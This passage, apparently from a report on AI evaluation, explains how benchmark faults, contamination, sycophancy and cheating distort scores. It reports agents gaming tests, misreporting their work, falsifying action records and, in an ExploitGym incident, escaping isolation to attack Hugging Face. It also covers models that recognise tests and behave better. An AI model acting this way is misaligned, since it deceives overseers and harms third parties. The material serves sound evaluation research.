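But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that should have been nearly impossible. One required a new setting called "edit_only", which the description didn't ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django, the software being fixed, had added this setting around version 4.1. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce specific details of some original fixes from memory. Faulty tests make this contamination a bigger advantage, because a model trained on the original fix can supply a required detail that a model working only from the description would miss. The less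 capable of two models could therefore score higher, much as system B does in the invented example.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the company Scale AI. It then audited that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automatic filter read the instructions, tests and model attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as possibly broken. AI agents investigated each flagged task several times, running the tests and inspecting the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. In this review, 200 tasks were judged broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task, forming their own view before seeing the automatic analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark.

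OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. The withdrawal came on 8 July, less than five months after the recommendation, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. An independent audit would carry more weight because OpenAI sells models that these benchmarks rank, although in this case the company was correcting its own advice.

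The true share of broken tasks could be higher, because neither the agents nor the engineers reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag. Tests that check too little are probably the easiest problem to miss, since nothing looks wrong when a model passes. Even among the flagged tasks, the engineers named weak tests as the main problem more than twice as often as the agents did (9.4% of the whole benchmark, against 4.1%).

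Models can pass broken tasks. The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3%, or 587 of 731 tasks, in eight months. If 200 to 249 tasks are broken, only 482 to 531 are sound, so the best model must have passed at least 56 broken tasks and perhaps more than 105. It may have passed them because the tests were weak, because it happened to match an unstated detail or because the original fix was in its training data. Arithmetic, such as treating 70% as full marks, therefore can't correct an old score. Researchers have to repair the tasks and run the models again.

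### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes each of the exam's questions as having an unambiguous, easily verified answer. Later in 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, checked the text-only biology and chemistry questions with the help of experts and AI. It estimated that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reported that the exam's expert reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully. In physics, *The Answer Is Not the Argument* found 16 wrong or physically impossible answers in a close reading of 99 questions.

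These figures don't give an error rate for the whole exam. The physics researchers selected text-only questions that needed several steps of reasoning, and a published paper that contradicts an answer may itself be wrong.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 HLE questions in *HLE-Verified*. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and the author's worked solution. Several models also attempted each question eight times, to flag questions where they persistently disagreed with the key. If a question looked repairable, two teams of experts independently proposed corrections, and a third group chose or combined them. Of the 2,500 questions, 668 (27%) passed unchanged, 1,143 (46%) needed revision and 689 (28%) remained uncertain.

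Many of the revisions changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect a model's score, so 46% is not the share of wrong answers. To measure how much the faults affected scores, Zhai and colleagues tested models on the text-only questions before and after revision, and reported separate results for those where the question or answer had changed.

| Accuracy (%) | All questions, original | All questions, revised | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, revised |
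|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 14.2 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0 | 38.2 | 14.2 | 48.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

For most models, the gain on all questions is about 26% of the gain on the changed ones, which implies that roughly a quarter of the text-only questions had a fault that could affect the score. GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first on the changed questions. The faulty key understated every model's performance, but correcting it did not change the models' ranking on the exam as a whole.

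The faulty answer key also made the models look more overconfident than they were, because some of the answers they gave confidently were right but had been marked wrong. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28, on a scale where 0 is perfect.

The revised scores may be slightly too high. The experts saw the models' answers while deciding what was wrong with a question, and if they tended to accept an answer that several models agreed on, the new key moved towards the models' answers. The researchers also work for Alibaba, which makes Qwen3-Max, but that model gained about as much as the others, so there is no sign that the revision favoured it.

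### Why hard benchmarks have more errors

The way people build very hard benchmarks tends to raise the share of questions with a wrong answer in the key. For Humanity's Last Exam, the organisers accepted only questions that leading models had failed. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong answer in the key, and the models can answer 80% of the other 950. The organisers reject those 760 as too easy and keep the remaining 190. They also keep almost all of the 50 faulty questions, because a model that answers one correctly is marked wrong. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% of those submitted to about 21% of the roughly 240 in the finished benchmark.

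Removing questions that have become too easy has a similar effect. *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes scoring models on 40 of the 70 research-level physics questions in the CritPt benchmark, after dropping 30 that seven leading models had solved in every attempt. A question with a wrong answer in the key is very unlikely to be among those 30. Three such questions would make up 4% of the original set but 7.5% of the smaller one. Checking the answer key therefore matters more as the questions get harder, and the CritPt team did revise its questions.

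Benchmarks written by experts can still contain many errors. Mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, and a typical problem takes a specialist hours to solve. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, after human review, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reported errors in 42% of them. The corrected benchmark has 338 problems.

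The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which organised Humanity's Last Exam, have also issued HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis found that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it, GPT-6 Astra 64% and Claude Fable 5.1 60%. These scores can't be compared directly with scores on the original exam, because HLE-Diamond has a different mix of questions as well as fewer faults.

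### Labels that record only a conclusion

A more careful author could have avoided the faults described so far. A field study in a large US hospital, first published in 2021, found a problem that would have remained even if nobody had made a mistake. *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2023) describes how the researchers spent 11 months observing managers evaluating five AI tools and conducted more than 40 long interviews.

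All five tools came with impressive accuracy figures. AI companies usually report the AUC, or area under the curve, which is the chance that a tool gives a higher risk score to a random patient with the disease than to a random patient without it. A perfect tool scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. But the developer learns who has the disease from the answer key, which for these tools consisted of experts' opinions. When the hospital tried the tools, none met the managers' expectations, and several did extremely poorly.

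One of the tools the managers examined looked for breast cancer in mammograms. In the developers' own test it had beaten every radiologist, a result that made headlines. The developers had created the answer key by asking a panel of radiologists to judge each case from a single mammogram. They considered the comparison fair because the radiologists and the tool had seen the same image.

The managers were shocked, because radiologists don't diagnose cancer from a single mammogram. A biopsy, together with the patient's health over the following years, is the best evidence of whether a diagnosis was right. Without a biopsy, a radiologist compares images from several appointments, looks at ultrasound and 3D scans, considers the patient's age and family history, and asks for more images if still unsure. If a tumour doesn't show up on one mammogram, the panel will label the case benign, and the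 test will count a tool that misses the tumour as correct. The hospital decided to develop a new tool with better labels.

Lebovitz and colleagues describe this as a difference between know-what and know-how. The labels recorded what the radiologists concluded, but their skill lies largely in how they deal with uncertainty before reaching a conclusion.

To score a tool, though, an answer key needs only correct answers, not a record of how radiologists work. A biopsy result, for example, contains no know-how. The missing know-how mattered here because the radiologists who wrote the labels couldn't use it, so their labels were less reliable. It matters more if the developer also trains the tool on those labels, because the tool then learns to imitate hurried judgements.

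Better labels are also hard to get. Most patients never have a biopsy, and doctors mostly biopsy those they already suspect of having cancer, so an answer key based only on biopsies would leave out many tumours that everyone missed. The mammogram case shows how expert labels can mislead, but the study observed one organisation and was not a controlled comparison. Some of the tools may have disappointed for other reasons, such as the hospital's patients or equipment differing from the developers'.

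### When experts legitimately disagree

Whether a patient has breast cancer is a matter of fact. Lebovitz and colleagues contrast this with outlining a brain tumour, where specialists have no agreed method for deciding whose outline is right. In recruitment, the makers of AI tools often count a candidate as good if the candidate passed every interview, but an employer might prefer to count those who did the job well for years. Checking cannot settle which answer key to use, because the choice depends on how a good candidate is defined.

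An answer key that records one opinion per case can make a system look better than the experts when it only gives the most common answer more often than they do. Suppose that on every test question, 60% of qualified experts would answer X and 40% would answer Y, and the key records the answer of one expert chosen at random. A system that always gives the majority answer scores 60%, while a second randomly chosen expert matches the key only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). The system needs no information the experts lack to get this eight-point lead. If the key records the majority answer instead, the system scores 100% and the average expert scores 60%.

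The tool that beat every radiologist may have had this kind of advantage, because a panel's combined opinion varies less than one person's, and a tool can learn to predict the panel's opinion. A comparison between a system and experts therefore needs an answer key that doesn't come from similar experts looking at the same material.

It isn't always obvious whether two experts disagree or one of them is mistaken. Zhai and colleagues corrected an answer about speculative decoding, a technique in which a small draft model proposes text and a larger target model accepts or rejects it. The question asked how often the target would accept the draft's proposals if both were the same model. The original answer was slightly less than 100% of the time, because chips round numbers differently in the two roles. The revised answer is 100%, because in theory the two models assign identical probabilities.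 An engineer could reasonably defend the original answer as what happens on real machines, so the question may be as much at fault as the key.

Evaluators can handle real disagreement by dropping the disputed cases, but this makes the test easier and removes the cases on which users may most want help. Zhai and colleagues instead kept their 689 uncertain questions as a separate set, noting why each was in doubt and what expertise would resolve it. Evaluators can also keep every expert's label instead of a single verdict. They can then count a system's answer as unusual if few experts share it, and report how often the experts agree with one another for comparison. For the three psychiatrists who rated AI advice on mental health, this would preserve the disagreement that averaging their ratings would remove.

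### Finding and fixing the faults

Mistakes are easier to find in a written answer key than in an experienced reviewer's overall verdict. People could find the faults described above only because the keys were in writing. An engineer can read a hidden test and show that it rejects a working program, and the hospital's managers could find out how the developers of the mammogram tool had made their labels. If a reviewer reads 100 outputs and reports that they look good, nobody can later check which ones the reviewer misjudged. Radiologists who looked at a single image and wrote nothing down would have made the same mistakes as the panel, and the managers would not have discovered them.

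This is a reason to keep records, including records of expert review. If a reviewer notes a verdict and a reason for each output, others can check both.

Amazon's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset* tests how much such checking can help. Specialists with PhD-level knowledge verified claims from AI-written research reports in their own fields, including some claims whose answers the researchers already knew. Working alone, the specialists were right about only 60.8% of these known claims. The researchers then added an AI fact-checker, which had to supply evidence and a written argument whenever it disagreed with a label. A specialist compared these with the reasons given for the existing label. If the challenge was stronger, the label was changed before the fact-checker was scored. After four rounds, accuracy on the known claims rose to 90.9%.

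The improvement probably comes from comparing two written cases, which is easier than searching the literature from scratch. But the fact-checker helps to write the key used to score it. If it made a persuasive case for a wrong answer, the specialists might accept it, and the error would then enter the key and be scored as correct. The hidden claims guard against this because their answers don't depend on the arguments. An organisation that uses the method without a set of known answers lacks this safeguard.

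Audits also tend to check only answers that were marked wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* rechecked only the questions that nearly every model got wrong, and OpenAI's first audit covered only tasks that its model often failed. This is efficient, but it can't find a wrong label that the models share or a weak test that lets bad code through, so the corrections tend to raise scores. To find those errors, an auditor also has to check answers that were marked right, and checking a random sample of all the questions avoids the bias.

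Errors can go uncorrected for a long time even in a written key. Developers used SWE-bench Verified for 18 months before OpenAI abandoned it, and they compared models on FrontierMath without knowing that two in five of its problems had errors. AI has made audits much cheaper, and Stewart (2026) mentions in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI now has an initiative to audit benchmarks.

Outsiders can't check questions that an evaluator keeps private, as with ConfidenceBench, and 60% of the Artificial Analysis index now comes from tests with private questions or answers. The owner of a private answer key may have little reason to look for mistakes in it. Artificial Analysis has partly solved this problem for AA-Omniscience, its own test of factual knowledge. After revising the ambiguous and wrong questions, it published a subset that gives results consistent with the private set, so outsiders can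 check a sample of the answers.

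## What a correct score leaves out and close reading finds

A benchmark with a perfect answer key can still mislead the people who rely on it, because it may not measure what they care about. Psychologists call the missing property construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure.

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, use driverless cars to illustrate the problem. Companies testing these cars on California's public roads have had to report their mileage and their disengagements, when the automated driving stopped and a person took over. The count may be accurate, but a company that tests on quiet roads will probably report fewer disengagements than one that tests in city traffic, even if its cars are no safer. Federal crash reports don't adjust for how far the cars drove, and a bigger fleet has more chances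 to crash. One study of Waymo's cars avoided this by comparing crashes over 7.14 million miles with a benchmark for human drivers, though its result applies only to the kinds of places and conditions those cars drove in.

Similarly, the share of a coding agent's programs that pass a benchmark's hidden tests can be higher than the share a company could use.

### Code that passes the tests but not the review

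The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from open-source projects, where programmers called maintainers decide which code changes to accept. In March 2026, METR published a study of how often maintainers would accept the AI-written changes that the benchmark counts as correct.

Four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects reviewed 296 changes by five models, the newest of which were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The changes covered 95 of the 500 tasks. Of these changes, 265 had passed the automated tests, and the other 31 had failed and served as a side check. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. They either accepted it or requested revisions and gave their main reason for doing so.

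A maintainer can reject good code, so METR also had to measure how often that happens. It included 47 changes that people had written and that the projects had really merged, or added to their code. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. In other words, they turned down about a third of the changes that their own projects had once approved. METR then adjusted the results for the models:

adjusted acceptance = share of AI changes accepted ÷ 0.68

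A model with 34% of its changes accepted therefore gets an adjusted rate of 50%. On average, the adjusted rates were 24 percentage points below the automated scores (standard error 2.7 points), compared with 35 points without the adjustment. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

Dividing by 0.68 is the right correction if all the human changes were good and the maintainers never accepted bad code. If they sometimes accepted bad code, the true share of good AI changes is lower than the adjusted rate. The 68% comes from only 47 changes, so its 95% interval runs from about 54% to 80%, which would put the gap between roughly 16 and 30 points. METR's standard error doesn't include this uncertainty.

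Much of the noise seems to concern finishing touches. The maintainers rejected a third of the human changes, but on average they rated the human changes as 90% of the way to acceptable. Strictness about details does not explain the gap, though, because the models' results were still about half of their automated scores when METR counted any change more than 80% of the way to acceptable as a pass.

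The maintainers rejected some changes because they didn't solve the reported problem, and others because they broke something else in the project. They also rejected working code that was badly written, for example because it was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. The first two reasons point to weak tests, while the third is about a quality that the tests don't try to measure.

Reading the code also revealed differences between models that the scores didn't show. Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had similar scores, passing the tests on 60, 61 and 63 of the 95 tasks. But according to the maintainers, the quality of GPT-5's code was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models, and Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mainly in quality.

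METR assumed that maintainers would have rejected every change that failed the tests. OpenAI found that many of the tests are too strict, which casts some doubt on this assumption, but in the side check the tests had rejected valid code on only one of 27 tasks. Correcting for such cases made little difference.

METR doesn't claim that the models are incapable of writing acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after getting comments, and better instructions might have prevented many of the rejections. Newer models may also do better. The review was somewhat artificial, because the maintainers lacked their usual automatic checks and may have recognised some of the human changes. Automated scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance did, but METR considers this weak evidence because the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a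 large margin of error, if only models that were the best at their release are included.

METR concludes that a score of 60% on the benchmark does not mean a model can resolve 60% of real problems, although scores are still useful for comparing models. This gap may also help explain why programmers in METR's first productivity trial were slower with AI, even though the best models at the time could already pass 40% to 52% of the benchmark's tasks.

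### An update that users liked

The maintainers were looking for familiar faults, but a developer releasing a chatbot also has to worry about faults that nobody has thought to look for.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished the release on a Friday and began withdrawing the update the following Monday.

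OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks that came before the release. The automatic tests generally looked good, including those of the model's behaviour. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users to compare their reactions with those of other users, and they seemed to like it. The only warning came from some of the expert testers who talk to each new model before release. They said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Some were worried about its tone and style, but the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI decided to trust the positive results.

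The A/B test measured user approval and product use, neither of which is ground truth about whether the model's replies were accurate or good for users. Approval is an especially poor check for sycophancy, since people tend to like being agreed with. The update had also added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so OpenAI was training the model partly on approval and then using approval to check the result. OpenAI believes that the update's combined changes weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy under control.

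OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The automatic tests may have accurately measured the qualities they covered.

OpenAI now thinks it should have paid more attention to the expert testers. That seems right, but one case doesn't show how reliable such testers are. If they feel that something is slightly off about most updates, that feeling is weak evidence against any particular update, and OpenAI doesn't report how often they doubted updates that turned out to be fine. Their comments were also too vague for anyone to know what to fix.

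OpenAI has since committed to testing for sycophancy before releases and to blocking them over qualitative concerns even when A/B tests look good. Sycophancy is also one of the 17 benchmarks in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026.

### Faults that users noticed first

Users liked the GPT-4o update before OpenAI recognised the fault. Anthropic's users have twice complained about faults that the company's evaluations had missed.

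In August and early September 2025, users reported that Claude's answers were getting worse. This looked like normal variation at first, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), but Anthropic eventually found three bugs in the systems that run the model. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reported that some requests went to the wrong servers, some outputs contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses too often.

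The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that its evaluations missed a decline in Claude's performance partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. A model that writes broken code and then repairs it gets full marks on a test that scores only the final result, but a user has to wait for the repair. Anthropic's privacy practices also made it harder to investigate users' complaints.

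The second case concerned complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes the company had made to the product.

| Change | Dates | What users noticed | What Anthropic's checks had found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March to 7 April | Less intelligent answers | Slightly worse results, much shorter waits |
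| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness and repetition | Nothing |
| Instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Worse code | No decline at first, then a 3% drop in one broader evaluation |

The evaluations detected the effect of the first change. Anthropic knew that less reasoning meant slightly worse results and thought users would accept this in return for speed, but many of them preferred to wait. Even when a score measures how much a change worsens results, only users can say whether the tradeoff is worth it to them.

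The bug affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. It got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests, and internal use by Anthropic staff. A test designer who assumes users work without a break has no reason to include an hour's pause. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug hard to reproduce, and finding the cause took over a week.

The drop from the third change was too small for many evaluations to detect. For example, a tester would need about 2,900 separate tasks per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in an agent's success rate from 80% to 77%. Anthropic saw no decline in several weeks of tests, and found the drop only after it used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the instructions to measure their effects.

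Users were right that something was wrong, but they couldn't know it had three causes. The changes affected different people at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Fortune (2026) reported that some users had cancelled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Such complaints are hard to interpret by themselves, since Anthropic initially had trouble distinguishing them from the usual variation in feedback. It credits users who sent specific, reproducible examples with helping it find the faults.

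These two cases are also known because the complaints proved justified. No one has counted how often users thought a model had got worse when nothing had changed.

### Passing a test by cheating

A score can also mislead because of how the model got it. In many cybersecurity tests, a model has to break into a simulated computer system and find a hidden string of characters, called a flag. A program can easily check that the flag is right, but not that the model found it by doing the task.

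Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, had 22 models attempt 23 of these tasks under three sets of instructions and audited the transcripts of all 1,518 attempts. With the ordinary instructions, the models passed on 41.5% of attempts but solved the task without cheating on only 26.1%, so 37.1% of the passes involved cheating. For some models, the pass rate was up to five times the rate at which they solved tasks without cheating.

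Earlier audits found much less cheating than Kouremetis did. One found it in 0.3% of the logs from a well-known cybersecurity benchmark. The closest equivalent in Kouremetis's results is the 15.4% of attempts that passed by cheating. The audits may have covered different models or conditions, so this difference doesn't prove that the earlier auditors overlooked anything.

Kouremetis also tested whether stricter instructions would reduce cheating. When the instructions listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and the instructions made four models cheat more.

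The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar behaviour in its own cybersecurity tests. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models cheated. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as using a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or against its rules, whether or not the model intends to deceive anyone. The more capable models did not consistently cheat more. AISI thinks this is because cheating depends on the details of a model's training as well as its ability.

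AISI used a model to search the transcripts for cheating and checked the model against examples that people had found. The model may still miss cases, so the rates are minimum estimates. AISI also has people review the transcripts for capability results it publishes.

Asking the models was much less reliable. They did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating, and Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for the step that counted as cheating. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. A reviewer looking for cheating therefore has to read the record of what the model did as well as its explanation.

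*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) argues that human inspection and model judges can both be unreliable. It instead builds detectable shortcuts into ordinary computing tasks, so that a program can record whether an agent takes one. This is another use of planted faults, and it provides an answer key for cheating, but only for the shortcuts the designers planted.

### How often current models cheat

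Gray Swan has tested 20 models for cheating on ordinary tasks. Its published rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines Gray Swan's figures with those in Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
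| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan's definition covers more than fooling a scoring program. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. The agent would still pass a check that measured only free space.

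Small differences in the table may be due to chance. For example, the interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Faisal also notes that Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but sells private evaluations to AI developers, so it has a commercial relationship with the industry it ranks.

The choice of scenarios matters as well. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 tie in Gray Swan's results, but they differ in another set of tests that give agents an opportunity to cheat, run by a researcher who posts as peralice. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports cheating rates of about 10% for Fable 5.2 and about 30% for Opus 5.5. Construct validity is a problem for tests of cheating too, because a low rate in one set of situations doesn't establish that a model is honest in others.

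Agents can cheat far more often when they work alongside other agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on 20,111 agents built on six models. When the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted", 94% cheated, although agents of this kind rarely cheated alone. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of the agents that saw it still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A company that plans to use agents in teams can't rely on a cheating rate measured on agents working alone.

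### Answers the model has already seen

Contamination inflates a score without the model breaking any rule. Suppose that a model can solve a share *a* of a benchmark's questions by itself and has memorised the answers to a random share *k* of them. Its score will be

*S* = *a* + *k*(1 − *a*)

If the model can solve 60% of the questions and has memorised a fifth of them, it scores 68%.

Transcripts reveal contamination only when a model writes something it could not have worked out from the question, as GPT-5.2 did when its reasoning included a detail from the history of the software it was fixing. If a model recalls an answer, the transcript may look the same as if it had found the problem easy. A stronger check is to write new questions of the same kind and equal difficulty and see whether the score falls. Lin and colleagues cite research in which conclusions from a benchmark changed when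 researchers collected a new test set.

Transcripts are more useful when a model looks up a published solution during the test, because they record the search. Some models in Kouremetis's study looked up solutions this way. Keeping questions private, as Gray Swan does, helps prevent models from either recalling answers or looking them up.

### Finding out what agents wanted

In July 2026, while OpenAI was running a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym, agents that were meant to be isolated from one another began exchanging messages and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 of them joined the attack.

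After studying about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, the investigators concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the benchmark's scoring program worked. Many agents had already concluded that their tasks were impossible and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. They recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined in because they thought it would help the group. Many people had assumed that the agents were trying to get the answers, and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) still described the attack that way in December.

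Because the agents weren't after the answers, removing the impossible tasks might do more to prevent a repeat than protecting the answer key better. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks can't be solved in the intended way, and METR thinks that this drove agents to look for ways to cheat. AISI saw its most persistent attempt at cheating on a task that a configuration error had made impossible.

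The scores would have shown little of this. By the end of the period investigated, the agents had not found a general way to fool the scoring program, so someone who saw only the scores would mostly have seen failures on impossible tasks.

The investigators checked whether their records of the agents' activity were complete by taking 100 random messages and looking for the action that had produced each one. They estimated that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Establishing motives is harder, because a model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced it, but here the agents' messages to one another provided a second source of evidence.

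The amount of text was a bigger problem. Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens, so the investigators delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits. These agents made serious mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to accept the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, which could make its behaviour seem more innocent than it was. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models involved in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had deliberately misled the investigators.

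The transcripts were not entirely trustworthy either, because agents had falsified part of the record of their actions in about 7% of them. All the cases the investigators found were small and obvious experiments, but more skilful falsification would be harder to notice.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in normal use. Neither its score nor a transcript of good behaviour would then reliably show what it does for real users. The hiring tests described earlier had this problem, because the models could usually identify them as tests of bias.

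Anthropic tries to measure evaluation awareness in its alignment audits by using interpretability tools to examine a model's internal activity. A judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more means the model seems to have treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that level, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

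These figures depend on tools that may misread a model, and they don't show what the model would have done if it had not suspected a test. Cheema mainly criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much awareness of being tested changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Anthropic acknowledges in its August risk report that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

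A tester can measure the effect on behaviour by giving a model the same task twice and changing only what it is told about the situation. peralice did this with a task that was easy to cheat on, adding one line in some runs to say that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The rates for the previous version, Fable 5.1, were 57% and 53%.

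The experiment covered a single task and took a couple of days, and its author calls the results very tentative. The extra line may also have worked as a hint to behave well, which is not quite the same as the model noticing a test by itself. But if Fable 5.2 does recognise tests and cheats less in them, its low cheating rates in other people's tests may understate how often it cheats outside them.

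Fable 5.2's low cheating rate surprised peralice, who skimmed the few transcripts that the automatic grader had marked as cheating. The model described its work convincingly enough that the grader seemed to be wrong. A closer reading showed that the grader was right, because the model had misreported the numbers in its own code, and the real numbers materially changed what its solution did.

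## How to combine scoring and reading

Evaluators can't write a test for a fault that nobody has noticed, so it usually makes sense to read some of a system's output before scoring any of it. *evals faq*, a guide for developers, recommends spending 30 minutes reading 20 to 50 outputs after every significant change. The reader notes what went wrong in each output and then groups the notes by type of failure.

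Husain (2026), in *The Revenge of the Data Scientist*, prefers counting specific failures to using ready-made scores for qualities such as helpfulness, because a developer who sees a low helpfulness score still doesn't know what to fix. Counting how often the system failed to pass a customer on to a human is more useful. Evaluators also need to turn vague impressions, such as the testers' feeling that the GPT-4o update was slightly off, into something they can count.

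A team that looks only at scores can miss defects. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) examined 100 test conversations with a food-ordering agent built for a Singapore coffee brand. The automatic check had reported no failures in any of them, but human review confirmed 23 distinct defects. The agent sometimes mishandled the customer's confirmation of an order and sometimes lost track of what was in the cart.

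The model judge had often noticed such problems, despite the paper's title. In one set, it noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. But the pass/fail check never used those notes, and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't reply or broke a fixed rule. Reviewers make mistakes too, so in the largest batch a sceptic tried to refute each of the 147 problems they suspected, and could not refute 85 of them.

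### Labels that two people agree on

The next step is to define each kind of failure clearly enough that two people reading the same output will label it the same way. Husain recommends pass or fail over a scale of 1 to 5, since a scale lets reviewers put off deciding what counts as a failure. He also cites research by Shreya Shankar and colleagues, who found that grading outputs helps people work out their criteria. Definitions tend to change once people start using them, so it is safer to settle them on one batch of outputs and measure reviewers' agreement on another.

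Suppose two reviewers label the same 100 outputs.

| | B says fine | B says faulty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A says fine** | 80 | 5 | 85 |
| **A says faulty** | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| **Total** | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 85%, but mainly because both call nearly everything fine. Of the 20 outputs that at least one of them called faulty, they agreed on only five. Cohen's kappa allows for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

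κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

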